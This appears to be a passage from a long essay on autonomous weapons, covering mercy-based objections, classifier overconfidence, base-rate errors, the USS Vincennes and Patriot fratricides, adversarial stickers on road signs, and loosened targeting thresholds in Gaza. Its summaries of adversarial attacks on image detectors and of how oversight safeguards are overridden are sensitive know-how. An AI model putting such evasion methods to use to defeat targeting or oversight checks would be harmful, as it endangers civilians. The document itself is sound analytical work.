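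Shany and Shereshevsky (2025), in *Programmed to Obey*, take the story from the philosopher Michael Walzer, who collected several like it. Both are professors of international law, and they assume for the sake of argument that autonomous weapons could follow the law of war as well as people do, or better. They object anyway:

1. The law of war permits soldiers to attack lawful targets but does not require them to.
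2. A soldier can always decide not to fire, while an autonomous weapon attacks whatever meets its criteria.
3. The freedom not to fire saves some lives and is part of the human dignity of both sides.
4. Therefore, even a perfectly lawful autonomous weapon takes something valuable out of war, and a human should be able to intervene in each attack unless the weapon would do a great deal of good.

They also worry that a large force of autonomous weapons might attack every target it lawfully could, which armies have never done. The war could then become far more destructive without anybody breaking the law.

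Kevin Jon Heller, a legal scholar whom Shany and Shereshevsky quote, thinks that critics of autonomous weapons compare them with an idealised human. A fair comparison must include soldiers who deliberately kill civilians as well as those who show mercy. The 2006 survey of American troops in Iraq suggests that soldiers often do not choose mercy when unsupervised.

Suppose soldiers come across 1,000 lawful targets and 1,000 civilians. They spare 20 of the lawful targets out of mercy and wrongly kill ten of the civilians. A machine in their place shows no mercy but wrongly kills only two civilians. It has saved eight civilians at the cost of 20 enemy soldiers. Whether that is an improvement depends on how much those soldiers' lives count, and on how many people they would have gone on to kill. (The numbers are invented, and nobody seems to know the real ones.)

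Shany and Shereshevsky answer that they are defending choice itself, a defense that does not depend on soldiers being kind. This avoids Heller's objection but makes the value of the choice harder to see. Since nobody wants to preserve a soldier's freedom to shoot civilians, Shany and Shereshevsky must mean only the freedom to do less than the law allows. A programmer might be able to provide at least some of that freedom.

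A weapon with a rule against attacking a lone, unarmed soldier who poses no immediate threat would have spared Orwell's man. It would also have spared the next man like him, whom a different soldier might have shot. Arkin's governor could include such a rule, since rules of engagement can be stricter than the law. If all that matters is the number of lives saved, a strict rule could do better than human discretion.

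Shany and Shereshevsky concede that such a weapon would weaken their argument, but they see little sign that states plan to build one. History gives some support to their doubt. In 2009 the ICRC said in published guidance that forces should use the least harmful means available even against lawful targets, which can mean capturing a person instead of killing him. Key states and legal commentators rejected much of this. An army that will not accept such a rule for its soldiers may not want it in its drones either, although restraint would be less risky there, since a drone that waits endangers only itself.

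Discretion still covers cases that nobody thought of. Probably no programmer would have written a rule about trousers. Human mercy can respond to a detail like that, which makes it both valuable and unreliable.

Shany and Shereshevsky's argument about openness has a further problem. They think it matters that the outcome of an attack is never fixed in advance, so that even a lawful target can hope somebody will spare him, if only on a whim. But a random number generator that called off one attack in 50 would also leave the outcome open, and nobody would call that mercy. The victim would still lack a person who could see a reason to spare him. The argument from mercy therefore partly depends on the argument about right reasons, and shares some of its difficulties.

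The philosopher Duncan MacIntosh argues instead that the rule of law favours using robots, because people apply the law with all their biases, while engineers could make robots that enforce it with perfect impartiality. This makes sense for prohibitions. If a soldier spares enemies who look like him and shoots those who do not, his discretion does not deserve protection. The argument makes much less sense for permissions, because a soldier who holds his fire when the law permits him to shoot leaves no law unenforced.

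Leveringhaus also values the freedom not to fire, and he responds to the complaint that modern weapons have already removed it. A pilot at 15,000 feet cannot see the people below in any detail, but he still has to decide whether to release the bomb. Once someone has launched an autonomous weapon, it may be too late for anyone to change their mind. Leveringhaus, like Shany and Shereshevsky, accepts that losing this freedom could be worth it if the weapons saved enough lives.

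The argument applies most clearly to weapons that target people. A torpedo operator never sees the submarine's crew, so replacing the operator with a machine removes little chance of mercy. The argument therefore supports the ICRC's proposed ban on using autonomous weapons against people better than it supports a ban on all autonomous weapons. It is not yet a strong legal argument. Shany and Shereshevsky admit that a ban is hard to find in the existing law of war, and rely instead on that law's general principle of humanity and on human rights law.

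### Cases that no program can decide

Englert, Siebert and Ziegler (2014), in *Logical Limitations to Machine Ethics with Consequences to Lethal Autonomous Weapons*, use a theorem from computer science to show that machines cannot always act morally:

1. The right choice sometimes depends on whether a computer program would ever do something harmful.
2. No program can work this out correctly for every possible program.
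3. Therefore, no computer-controlled machine can make the right choice in every case.

In one example, an engineer with a criminal past has written the software that controls a set of railway points, and she hands over the complete code. A robot guard should keep her in custody if any input would make the software send a train into a group of workers, and release her otherwise. There is a right answer and the robot has all the information, but no program can find the answer in every such case.

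The reason is the halting problem, which is how to tell whether a program will eventually stop or run forever. Suppose someone claims to have a checker that answers this correctly for any program and any input. You could use it to build another program, called Contrary. When you give Contrary a program, it uses the checker to test whether that program would stop if it received its own code as input. Contrary runs forever if the checker's answer is "yes" and stops if the answer is "no".

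When Contrary is given its own code, it runs forever if the checker's result is "stops", and it stops if the result is "runs forever". Either result is wrong, so no perfect checker can exist.

Even if the engineer promised that her software always finishes quickly, the robot could not always tell whether it was safe. Given an input of *n* digits, the software could run the first *n* steps of another program, *B*, and misdirect the train only if *B* had stopped by then. Every run would be short, but a dangerous input would exist if and only if *B* eventually stops. A robot that could always tell whether the software was safe could therefore solve the halting problem.

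In the military version, terrorists have tampered with the software of self-driving vehicles and are crashing whole convoys. The army sends drones to land on suspicious vehicles, inspect their code and use deadly force only if the code is malicious. By the same reasoning, the drones will sometimes misjudge the code or never reach a decision.

The mathematics is correct, but it matters little for most weapons. The theorem rules out a checker that is right about every possible program, but still allows one that is right about almost every program it will meet and returns "don't know" for the rest. If the drone holds fire whenever the result is "don't know", some terrorists will escape, but it will not kill anybody just because it ran out of time. Englert and colleagues acknowledge that the hard cases may be rare and artificial.

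A narrow mission can avoid the problem altogether. The Harpy compares a radar signal with a library of a fixed size, and the comparison always ends. The signal may be misleading, but that is a problem with the evidence that a human would also have. Englert and colleagues also don't claim that a human guard could do better than the robot, so the railway example gives no reason to prefer soldiers.

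Their result is more useful as a warning about the weapon's own software. No general method can check whether an arbitrary program contains hidden harmful behaviour, which is worrying if an army buys components from a foreign company. Englert and colleagues would therefore require manufacturers to supply a computer-checkable proof that the software meets its specification. This is possible because the manufacturer can write the code with the proof in mind. Such a proof should be much easier to produce for a weapon with two simple rules than for one with hundreds, which is a point in favour of bounded morality.

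They also fear that governments will use the theorem to excuse war crimes as mathematically unavoidable errors. It would be a bad excuse, because the theorem doesn't show that any particular killing was unavoidable.

### A weapon that never erred

An autonomous weapon that never made a mistake within its bounds would attack only lawful targets and never cause excessive harm to civilians. The arguments that no one can codify ethics and that some cases are undecidable are reasons to expect mistakes, so they would not count against this weapon. Sparrow's main reply to Arkin is that an army cannot excuse negligently killing two civilians for every ten combatants by pointing out that other armies kill three. That reply would not apply either, because this weapon would kill nobody through negligence.

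The objections about right reasons, respect and mercy would remain, because they don't depend on the weapon making mistakes. The real disagreement is about how much they should count, which Kahn (2022) tests with a series of cases in *Lethal autonomous weapon systems and respect for human dignity*.

In the simplest case, an officer in a just war has to capture an important position. The only soldiers available will probably attack civilians on the way, but the officer also has advanced autonomous weapons that are very good at telling combatants from civilians. Kahn thinks respect for dignity permits the officer to use the weapons, and requires it if capturing the position would also prevent mass atrocities. In a further case, a well-behaved company of soldiers is also available, but the weapons are even more reliable. Kahn thinks the officer should still use the weapons, unless there is some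 other strong reason against it.

Kahn takes seriously the feeling that killing by machine is degrading. He imagines a university that sends a robot to exterminate the vermin in a derelict building. Few people would object, but sending a similar robot against soldiers seems to treat them as vermin. Kahn is willing to grant that this expresses contempt for them. But he distinguishes violations of basic dignity, such as torture, rape and slavery, from violations of non-basic dignity, which are lesser insults. He places failing to protect civilians in the first category and contempt for combatants in the second, and gives basic dignity priority.

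Kahn admits to stating this priority "rather dogmatically", and someone who thinks that killing by machine violates basic dignity would not accept it. Asaro holds that people have a duty never to delegate the decision to kill, and Owuamanam treats delegating it as crossing a moral line. For them, no gain in accuracy would justify it. But the first case is difficult for this view, because its defenders would have to tell the civilians near the position that they must face the worse soldiers so that humans, rather than machines, kill the enemy combatants.

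Owuamanam also objects that the people most likely to face autonomous weapons are those who cannot build or deter them, while the side that owns the weapons can kill without risking its own soldiers. Owuamanam compares this with the Maxim gun, an early machine gun that British colonial forces used against men with spears in the First Matabele War of 1893. A machine that obeys every rule could still make such one-sided wars easier to start. But remotely piloted drones raise the same problem, so it is not an objection to autonomy in particular.

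Kahn's officer has to choose between bad soldiers and a good machine, but in practice there is often the third option of using the same sensors and software and having a person approve each attack. This could preserve most of the machine's accuracy while keeping someone who can refuse. It works only if that person has time to think, since Asaro points out that a badly trained operator who hurriedly approves a list of targets may be no better than an automaton. Where the person has time and a working link, even a fairly weak objection to autonomous killing is enough to favour human approval, because requiring it would sacrifice little. The objection has to be much stronger where jamming has cut the link or an incoming missile leaves two seconds to respond.

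## Can the weapon tell whether it is in a case it was built for?

A person who approves each attack may notice when something is odd. An autonomous weapon operates without that check, so its software must correctly classify every object it finds, for example as a radar or a tank. The software or its users must also detect when the situation is one the designers did not plan for. Bounded morality offers good behaviour only in the situations the weapon was designed for, so a weapon that classifies well can still do great harm if nothing stops it in other situations.

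### Two recognition tasks

It is tempting to think that a weapon with 99% confidence in its target must be on familiar ground. The arithmetic inside a typical image classifier shows why this is wrong. The software computes a raw score *z* for each category it knows, then turns the scores into percentages that add up to 100. For a weapon that knows only launchers, tanks and buses, the confidence that an object is a launcher is

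*p*(launcher) = e^*z*(launcher) ÷ [e^*z*(launcher) + e^*z*(tank) + e^*z*(bus)]

Say a clear picture of a rocket launcher scores 6 for launcher, 1 for tank and 0 for bus. The formula gives 99.1% for launcher. Then the camera finds an ice-cream van, which was in none of the training pictures. It matches nothing well, and scores 2, −3 and −4. The result for launcher is again 99.1%, because only the gaps between the scores matter and the gaps have not changed. The figure means that the van looks much more like a launcher than like a tank or a bus. It doesn't mean that the van looks like a launcher. (The scores are invented.)

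Real networks do this too. *Deep Neural Networks are Easily Fooled* (Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune, 2015) showed that a leading image network could be over 99% confident that an image was a lion when people saw only television static.

Engineers can partly remedy this by checking the raw scores as well as the percentages. In the example, the drop from 6 to 2 would be a warning. They can also add a "none of these" category, or run several separately trained networks and have the weapon hold fire when the results differ. But some unfamiliar objects will score highly by chance, and nobody can collect training pictures of everything the designers failed to think of.

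A more basic limit is that these methods examine only what the sensor picks up. A Harpy receives the same signal from a hostile radar in a hospital courtyard as from one in a field. The radar is a familiar target in both places, so analyzing the signal cannot reveal the hospital. The weapon would need a map, another sensor, or a person who knew about the hospital.

*Reliability Standards for (Autonomous) Weapons* discusses a similar example, a missile that homes in on the strongest radio source in its search area and cannot tell civilian sources from military ones. If it hits a civilian transmitter, the article argues, the missile has done what anyone should have expected, and the fault lies with the people who fired it there. That seems right about blame. But because the missile cannot tell whether it is in a case it was built for, people have to determine that before launch.

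Operators can tell whether a weapon is in a case it was built for only if they know its limits. Scharre (2016), in *Autonomous Weapons and Operational Risk*, argues that this is manageable for very simple weapons in controlled settings but gets harder as weapons become more complex, because operators can no longer predict when the weapons will fail. Extra software meant to detect strange situations may catch some of them, but it also adds complexity, which makes the weapon's behaviour harder to predict.

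### The same software in a village and in a trench

How reliable a classification is also depends on how many of the people nearby are fighters. The hypothetical numbers below show this for a classifier that correctly identifies 95% of fighters and 95% of civilians, used first in a village and then in a trench.

| | Village | Trench | Village, better software |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fighters present | 10 | 100 | 10 |
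| Civilians present | 990 | 5 | 990 |
| Accuracy on fighters | 95% | 95% | 95% |
| Accuracy on civilians | 95% | 95% | 99.9% |
| Fighters flagged | 9.5 | 95 | 9.5 |
| Civilians flagged | 49.5 | 0.25 | 1 |
| Share of those flagged who are fighters | 16% | over 99% | 91% |

In the village the software flags about 59 people, and five out of six of them are civilians. Its error rate is the same in the trench, but it flags few civilians there because almost none are present.

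The odds that a flagged person is a fighter are the odds before the flag, multiplied by the share of fighters flagged and divided by the share of civilians flagged. In the village the odds start at 1 to 99. The software multiplies them by 95 ÷ 5, or 19, which still leaves them at about 1 to 5. If the software wrongly flagged only 0.1% of civilians instead of 5%, the odds after a flag would be 50 times higher. With the software unchanged, they are nearly 2,000 times higher in the trench, where the odds start at 20 to 1. For a flag in the village to be as reliable as one in the trench, the software could wrongly flag only about one civilian in 40,000.

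So commanders can usually gain more by choosing the setting than engineers can by improving the software. This is good evidence for the ICRC's proposed limits on use. But the better software still cuts the number of civilians flagged in the village from about 50 to one, which matters a lot if fighting is going to reach the village anyway.

The example also exposes a weakness in thresholds like the one in Arkin's governor. Suppose the developers test the classifier on equal numbers of fighters and civilians. Of the people it flags, 95% are fighters, so they set it to report a certainty of 0.95, which meets a threshold of 0.95. In the village it still reports 0.95, although only 16% of the people it flags are fighters. Somebody has to enter how many civilians the software should expect, and that number can change after launch. If another 990 civilians take shelter along the trench, the share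 of flagged people who are fighters falls from over 99% to about 66%, but the reported certainty stays the same.

Real errors are also less random than those in the table. The civilians the software flags might be mostly men carrying shovels, and the same software would probably flag them again on a second look.

### The USS Vincennes

On 3 July 1988, while fighting Iranian speedboats near the Strait of Hormuz, the crew of the American cruiser USS Vincennes mistook Iran Air Flight 655 for an Iranian F-14 fighter and shot it down with two missiles. The airliner was on a regular flight to Dubai, and all 290 people on board died.

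A person decided to fire on the Iran Air flight, so this was not a case of an autonomous weapon. But the ship's Aegis combat system recorded its data, so investigators could compare them with what the crew reported. The US Department of Defense's *Formal Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight* (1988) found that the Aegis data were correct where the crew's account differed. Aegis had the aircraft climbing past 12,000 feet at about 380 knots, while members of the crew remembered it at 7,800 feet and descending, at 445 knots.

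The misreading began with an identification code. A warship sends a radio query, and a device on the aircraft replies in one of several modes. Flight 655 gave only the civilian reply. An operator had selected the airliner as it took off from Bandar Abbas, an airfield that airliners shared with fighters, but for almost 90 seconds his equipment stayed set to receive replies from the airfield as the airliner flew away. It picked up a code, probably from a military aircraft on the ground, that the crew associated with F-14s.

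The crew had chances to correct this. *The Fog of War* (Cox, 2018), a US Navy history, recounts that a sailor checked the published timetable but overlooked the flight, partly because it was 27 minutes late, the room was dark, and Dubai was in a different time zone. An officer called out that the aircraft might be commercial, and the captain raised a hand to acknowledge it.

It is less clear why the crew thought the aircraft was descending. The investigators suggested stress and scenario fulfilment, the explanation Arkin uses. In Cox's more mechanical explanation, the computer had given the airliner a new track number and reassigned its old one, 4474, to an American jet descending over the Gulf of Oman. When the captain asked about 4474, the reply accurately described the American jet instead of the airliner. The official timeline gives this explanation some support because it lists track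 4474 at 448 knots, very close to the speed the crew remembered.

*Machine Failing* (2024), an academic article on software in military accidents, puts more of the blame on the designers. The display had no indicator of whether an aircraft was climbing or descending, so operators had to work it out during a battle by comparing altitude readings from different moments. An engineer who had served on warships in Vietnam had argued unsuccessfully for such an indicator in the 1970s.

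The case gives Arkin some support, because the investigators wrote that the captain might not have fired if he had relied only on the system's data. But Admiral William Crowe, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, noted in his review that Aegis could not identify types of aircraft and had never been advertised as able to. Without the F-14 label, the crew would have gone on treating the plane as "unidentified assumed hostile", and Crowe doubted that they would have acted differently. An automatic system would have needed its own rule for unidentified aircraft that came closer and ignored warnings, as the airliner did.

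Some current systems use a rule of that kind. Undark's *The Technology for Autonomous Weapons Exists. What Now?* describes DroneHunter, a drone from the American company Fortem that catches other drones in a net after a person has authorised the hunt. DroneHunter can warn an approaching drone with lights and sirens, and if the drone keeps coming, the software classes it as probably hostile. The rule is reasonable when the worst mistake is catching a child's toy drone. Flight 655 also kept coming after ten radio warnings, but the American ships sent none of them on the air traffic control frequencies, which the pilot was using for much of the flight.

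The Vincennes was also operating outside the conditions that suited it. Crowe noted that operating close to a land-based airfield could severely erode the advantages of Aegis, such as long warning times. According to *Machine Failing*, crews in the system's earlier trials could roughly predict when the test threats would come and from where. No alarm on the ship could have alerted the captain that his situation differed from the tests.

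The captain of the USS Sides, a less advanced ship nearby, came closest to noticing. He saw that the plane was climbing steadily, showed no fighter radar, and did not react when his ship pointed its missile radar at it, and he concluded that it was an airliner. But he assumed that the Vincennes had better information, and did not pass on his conclusion.

### The Patriot losses of 2003

The Patriot is an American air defence system that can fire at incoming missiles automatically. Ballistic missiles are among the easiest targets in war to identify, so the Patriot should be a good candidate for bounded rules. The Defense Science Board (2005), a panel that advises the Pentagon, found that during the 2003 invasion of Iraq, Patriot crews engaged all nine missiles that threatened the areas they were defending, with eight confirmed successes and one probable. The crews also shot down two friendly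 aircraft, killing three airmen.

Counts of these incidents differ. Hawley's *Patriot Wars* (2017) gives two friendly aircraft in 11 engagements, or 18%. *Machine Failing* gives three incidents in 12, or 25%, because it includes an American F-16 whose pilot fired on a Patriot battery after its radar locked on to him. The pilot mistook the battery for an enemy one, and nobody died.

The Board's figures are a real version of the village example. Coalition aircraft flew 41,000 sorties during the 30 days in which the nine missiles arrived, or more than 4,000 sorties per missile. Two losses in 41,000 sorties is about one in 20,000, so the Patriots avoided shooting down friendly aircraft in more than 99.99% of sorties. Yet almost one in five of the things they shot at was friendly. The error rate per sighting would be even lower than the rate per sortie if, as the Board thought possible, 60 batteries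 observed friendly aircraft millions of times. Brookings' *Understanding the errors introduced by military AI applications* also treats the losses as a problem of finding a few real targets among many possible false ones.

In the first loss, on 23 March, the Patriot's software misclassified a British Tornado returning to base in Kuwait as an anti-radiation missile, the type that homes in on radars. According to the British Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004), the criteria for identifying these missiles were very broad because programmers had based them on anti-radiation missiles from all over the world. The Tornado met the criteria as it began its descent. The inquiry thought that they should have been much tighter and based on what Iraq actually had.

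Several safeguards then failed together. The aircraft's identification device did not reply, probably because of a power fault that the cockpit did not display. The battery had not loaded the codes for a simpler backup signal. Its communications equipment was still on the way from the United States, so the crew knew little about what else was in the air. They had about a minute to decide and had been trained to react quickly and trust the system. If they had waited, the software would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its path changed.

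After the loss of the Tornado, commanders kept the launchers on standby so that people could take a second look before anything fired. The second loss began on 2 April, when the system reported an incoming ballistic missile that did not exist. Hawley attributes the false track to radar interference, and *Machine Failing* adds that such tracks could appear when several Patriot radars close together followed the same aircraft. The officer in charge ordered the launchers to "ready", intending only to prepare them. But the batteries were in automatic mode, so one of them fired as soon as its launcher was ready. Its missile hit a US Navy F/A-18 and killed the pilot, Nathan White. Scharre suggests that the missile may have locked on to the nearest aircraft when it found nothing else, although investigators never established this.

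The officer had misunderstood a system that was itself wrong about what was in the sky, and an Army board recommended reprimanding him. Hawley, an Army psychologist who had worked on the Patriot since the 1970s, thought this unfair because the crews had done what they were trained to do. White's father similarly did not hold the young operators responsible, he told the Washington Post in a 2004 article kept by the AI Incident Database.

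Hawley traces the deeper problem to the origin of the Patriot's automatic mode. An engineer told him that the contractor had adapted its logic from Safeguard, a system for shooting down nuclear missiles at the edge of space. That logic was reasonable for Safeguard, because hardly anything friendly flies that high and people would accept a high risk of mistakes in a nuclear war. But the Army used it in the Patriot, which works much lower down, among ordinary aircraft.

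A weapon can end up outside the cases it was built for simply by being left on too long. In 1991 a Patriot failed to stop an Iraqi missile that killed 28 American soldiers in Dhahran, Saudi Arabia. Its software lost precision when the computer ran for a long time without a restart. Specialists knew about the fault and had written a fix, but did not hurry to install it because they thought crews were unlikely to run the computer for that long.

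People sometimes notice errors that a machine cannot detect. In September 1983 a Soviet warning system reported five American nuclear missiles, and Stanislav Petrov, the officer on duty, reported a malfunction instead of an attack. The satellites had detected sunlight reflecting off clouds. Petrov had no better sensor data than the computer, but he reasoned that nobody would start a nuclear war with five missiles. Designers could have programmed that particular check if they had thought of it.

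Involving a human does not reliably solve the problem. People were involved in the decisions on the Vincennes and in both Patriot losses, and in December 2024 the crew of another American cruiser shot down a friendly jet over the Red Sea. TWZ's *How USS Gettysburg Ended Up Shooting Down A Navy F/A-18 Super Hornet* attributes that loss to many problems, some of them systemic. People help most when they have time and know something the software does not. The Patriot crew that shot down the Tornado had about a minute and little information beyond what their own system gave them.

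### Altered images and decoys

In all these cases the confusion was accidental. An enemy can also create it on purpose.

The best-known experiments used road signs. In *Robust Physical-World Attacks on Deep Learning Visual Classification*, Eykholt and colleagues (2018) put a few black and white stickers that looked like ordinary vandalism on a stop sign. Their classifier classified it as a speed limit sign in every laboratory picture and in 84.8% of the video frames they filmed from a moving car.

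*Standard Detectors Aren't (Currently) Fooled by Physical Adversarial Stop Signs* (Lu and colleagues, 2017) replied to an early version of Eykholt's work. Eykholt's classifier worked on pictures already cropped to the sign, whereas a detector has to find the sign in a whole scene, at changing distances and angles. Lu's group argued that this would probably disrupt the pattern, and two standard detectors recognised the altered signs. Galliott and Scholz drew on this reply when they argued that a missile could recognise a red cross.

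Lu and colleagues were right to include "currently" in their title, because in 2018 Eykholt's group designed new stickers and posters specifically to beat a detector. *Physical Adversarial Examples for Object Detectors* reports that the detector missed the sign in over 85% of frames indoors. Outdoors, it missed the sign in 72.5% of frames with the poster and 63.5% with the stickers. The reply by Lu and colleagues was therefore correct about the signs they tested, but it did not show that detectors are safe.

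Later work is slightly less alarming. *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition* (Wang et al., 2025) tested published attacks against sign-reading systems in cars on the market. Some attacks worked every time against particular systems, but most did much worse than the earlier papers would suggest. One reason was that many of the cars kept a sign in memory once they had detected it, so an attack had to work from the first frame. An enemy who wants to hide a tank would therefore gain a lot from knowing which software the drone uses and having a copy to practise on.

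Armies can also use cruder methods. Russia has laid car tyres along the wings of parked bombers, and in 2024 Schuyler Moore, then the chief technology officer of US Central Command, said that this makes it hard for many image-recognition programs to identify the aircraft. Decoys instead give the weapon a false target that fits its profile. A rubber tank that draws a drone away from a real tank wastes the drone and may do no harm to civilians, but the danger to them is greater when somebody puts the decoy next to a house.

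Altered images and decoys can make a bounded weapon miss a target or attack the wrong thing. If a sticker hides a tank, the weapon fails safely because it doesn't attack. If a pattern makes a bus look like a tank, the weapon kills the passengers. An enemy army rarely has a reason to disguise its own buses this way unless it wants to discredit the attacker. So accidental resemblance is probably the bigger risk for civilians, while deception is the bigger risk for the army using the weapon.

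### Surrender and wounds

When an enemy soldier raises his hands to surrender, the law forbids attacking him. The software may correctly classify him as an enemy soldier but fail to recognize that he is surrendering.

Although Robert Sparrow opposes these weapons, he thinks in *Twenty Seconds to Comply* (2015) that one which cannot recognise surrender may still be acceptable if it strikes soon after launch. Nobody expects an artillery shell to turn back when its targets surrender, and a drone that strikes 20 seconds after launch is not very different. The comparison fails for a drone that circles over a trench for six hours, because people may surrender at any time during those hours and it would still target them.

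The signs of surrender are hard to define. A person can surrender by raising both hands, waving a shirt, lying face down or walking slowly towards the enemy without a weapon, but may also do any of these things for other reasons. Soldiers have sometimes managed to surrender to machines. In 1991 Iraqi troops on Faylaka Island, near Kuwait, waved white cloths at an unarmed American drone that was spotting targets for a battleship, and their surrender worked because people were watching the drone's video.

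Wounds are probably harder to recognize, because a wounded man may not signal anything. On a heat sensor, a man lying still behind a wall may look the same whether he is hurt, asleep or aiming a rifle. The most likely reason he is lying there also changes during the battle. Before the first explosion, most of the men lying at the edge of a trench are there to shoot, but ten minutes later many of them may be casualties. A classifier trained on pictures from before the attack would often give wrong answers with high confidence.

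A drone can risk waiting, as Arkin argues, but waiting helps only if another minute of watching reveals a clearer sign, such as a hand moving towards a trigger, and if the designers have made the drone hold fire in doubtful cases.

The problem is sometimes easy for weapons that attack only objects. A radar crew can stop a Harpy by switching off the radar, if they know that this works.

### What AI-guided drones do in the field

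Drones in Ukraine should provide the best evidence on recognition, since both armies have used them in large numbers. There are several published figures, but most don't measure recognition.

Kateryna Bondar of the Center for Strategic and International Studies, an American research institute, gives one of the few hit rates in *Ukraine's Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare* (2025). She reports that automatic guidance raises the share of drones that reach and hit their targets from 10–20% to around 70–80%. This improvement is plausible, but in most such strikes a pilot has already picked the target. The figure therefore measures how well the software tracks a chosen target, not how often it would mistake a tractor for a tank.

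UNITED24 Media's *What Can Ukraine's Battlefield AI Do?* reports that Ukrainian software takes 2.2 seconds to detect Russian equipment. The outlet is backed by the Ukrainian government, and the figure measures speed, not accuracy. Martyshchenko's *Found It, Hit It*, for Radio Svoboda, quotes an enthusiastic description of software that finds a target from a kilometre away, before the person using it can see anything there. This is also when that person is least able to check the target. Jamming makes this worse. UNN's *Without GPS and Constant Communication* (2026) explains that AI helps drones recognise targets and correct their course while electronic warfare is disrupting them, which is often when nobody can intervene.

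The evidence on drones that choose their own targets is mostly anecdotal. The account of the test near Bakhmut comes from one developer, Oleksandr Kokhanovskyi. He said that the drones lost contact with their operator after entering the area, and that destroyed equipment and dead Russian soldiers were there afterwards (Sizov, 2026, *Ukrainian AI Drone Destroys Russians on the Battlefield for the First Time*). Nobody has published how many objects the drones flew past, or whether they attacked anything they should not have. According to a United Nations report cited by Undark, a drone may have attacked militia fighters by itself in Libya in 2020, but it is difficult to prove that no human was involved.

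The closest figures to the percentages in the village example come from Gaza, though they concern software that suggests human targets, not a weapon. Israeli intelligence officers told +972 Magazine in 2024 that the army had checked several hundred people its Lavender system had marked as militants, and found that about 90% were marked correctly. The officers were anonymous, and the Israeli army denies that it uses a system to identify terrorists. Even if the figure is right, about one in ten of the people marked was not a militant. The check also did not cover who else would be nearby when a marked person was bombed.

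More training data should help with classification. The American company Enabled Intelligence plans to train targeting software on 500,000 hours of drone footage from Ukraine (Hale, 2026, *'Half a million hours of Ukraine conflict drone footage' to be used*). Its chief executive, Peter Kant, stresses that the footage is real, not simulated, and Sizov adds that it covers many kinds of weather and terrain. Software trained on it will probably be much better at telling one armoured vehicle from another through smoke. But civilians have left much of the front line, so the footage may contain few school buses or market stalls. A drone trained on it and sent to a city would face cases it was not built for, and its confidence figures might not show this.

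In *Why we should limit the autonomy of AI-enabled weapons* (Fleming, 2025), the legal scholar Nehal Bhuta asks whether autonomous weapons might produce too many false positives, cases where a weapon flags something that is not a target, and answers that "we don't really know yet". A few months before he spoke, Ukrainian drones had used machine learning to pick out and strike targets deep inside Russia. An army could measure the false positive rate by flying unarmed drones with the same software over places where people already know what is on the ground, and counting everything they would have attacked. No army appears to have published such a test.

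## Do the limits hold once a war is under way?

Such a test would measure a weapon at one set of settings. The army that owns the weapon can change those settings soon afterwards, and during a war it will often want to.

An owner can loosen a bounded weapon's limits by lowering the certainty required before it attacks, accepting more civilian deaths per attack, overriding it when it blocks an attack, or sending it on missions nobody designed it for. With Arkin's governor, an officer could cut the threshold for combatants from 0.95 to 0.80, rate the target as more necessary so that the damage table permits more collateral damage, or override the governor at the cemetery. He could also fly a drone over a market town when its rules were written for convoys on open roads. That last change leaves the software untouched, so an inspector who checked only the code would miss it.

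Lowering a threshold does more harm than it seems to, because it adds the people the software was least sure about. Suppose the software marks 1,000 people as fighters and is right about 90% of them, so 100 are civilians. Officers then lower the threshold, and it marks another 1,000, of whom only 75% are fighters. Overall accuracy falls from 90% to 82.5%, which doesn't sound terrible, but the number of civilians marked rises from 100 to 350. If the officers also raise the number of bystanders they will risk per attack from five to 20, the bystander deaths their rules allow go from 5,000 to 40,000. (The numbers are invented.)

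### The responsibility advisor

In *Responsibility and Lethality for Unmanned Systems*, Arkin, Wagner and Duncan describe a "responsibility advisor", software they designed to make clear who is responsible when a human sends out an armed robot or overrules its governor.

Before the mission, the advisor checks whether the operator is authorised and when he last trained. The operator picks a mission that a commander has already approved. He then reads, in plain language, every obligation that could make the robot fire, along with news cases that raised similar issues, and accepts the obligations one at a time. He must also accept any prohibition that has changed since his training. Finally, he types his name to take responsibility.

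During the mission, the governor's permission to fire is either on or off, and an override flips it.

| Governor | Operator | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Forbids the attack | Does nothing | The weapon cannot fire |
| Forbids the attack | Overrides | The weapon can fire |
| Permits the attack | Does nothing | The weapon can fire |
| Permits the attack | Overrides | The weapon cannot fire |

To make the robot fire against the governor's judgement, two people, ideally the operator and his immediate superior, must send separate coded messages. The system first shows the operator every prohibition he is about to break, with the reasons for it, and he must acknowledge each one. It logs the override and sends the record to military lawyers and to "International Authorities". One person can stop an attack without explaining why beforehand.

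The override matters in both directions because the governor can refuse a lawful attack that would save a platoon, or permit an attack on a bus that the sensors have labelled a troop carrier. The second mistake is usually worse and harder to undo, so it makes sense that stopping an attack is easier than forcing one. Arkin and his co-authors even suggest that it may be wise to omit the override towards firing, so that the system can err only by holding fire.

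The table has a flaw if engineers follow it literally. Say the governor permits an attack and the operator overrides it, so the weapon cannot fire. A minute later an ambulance pulls up and the governor's output changes to "forbid". If the operator's override is still on, it reverses the new output too, and the weapon can fire even though the operator used the override as an emergency stop. The two-key rule would prevent this if the software applied it to every change that results in permission to fire, but separate controls for stopping and firing would be safer.

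The two keys may also be less independent than they look. One of the test scenarios comes from a video in which an Apache helicopter fires on three men planting a bomb and kills two. Somebody then instructs the pilot to kill the wounded survivor. If the pilot's superior gave that order, the superior would presumably have turned the second key too. The report to outside lawyers might have deterred them both, although an army at war may not want to send such reports.

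In a small test, an experimenter played a new user in two scenarios, and the advisor displayed the right obligations and prohibitions. The test left to later experiments the question of whether the advisor makes anyone behave better.

A larger gap concerns gradual change. Arkin and colleagues borrow Michael Walzer's distinction between overriding the law of war in an "imminent catastrophe" and slowly eroding it because the cause seems so urgent that the enemy's rights count for less. The advisor is designed for the catastrophe, but officers can erode the law without overriding anything, by writing looser orders for the next mission.

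The coded law itself has some protection. The governor requires two people to change it, and the advisor requires operators to acknowledge in writing any change made after their training. But the advisor's design mentions no second key for lowering a certainty threshold or raising the permitted damage. An operator might therefore be able to accept looser settings for a whole mission with only his own signature, even though he might need two keys to bomb one cemetery.

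### Changed thresholds in Gaza

The best-documented case of an army changing such numbers in wartime is Israel's AI-supported targeting in Gaza. These systems advise people and are not autonomous weapons, because officers approve the targets and other people carry out the strikes.

Six intelligence officers told +972 Magazine in April 2024 that Lavender gave people in Gaza a score from 1 to 100 for how likely they were to be militants, and that it marked as many as 37,000 in the early weeks of the war. The number marked depended on the cut-off score commanders chose, which was not fixed. One officer said that a broader definition of a Hamas operative had brought in police and civil defence workers. Another said he spent about 20 seconds on each person, mostly to check that the target was a man.

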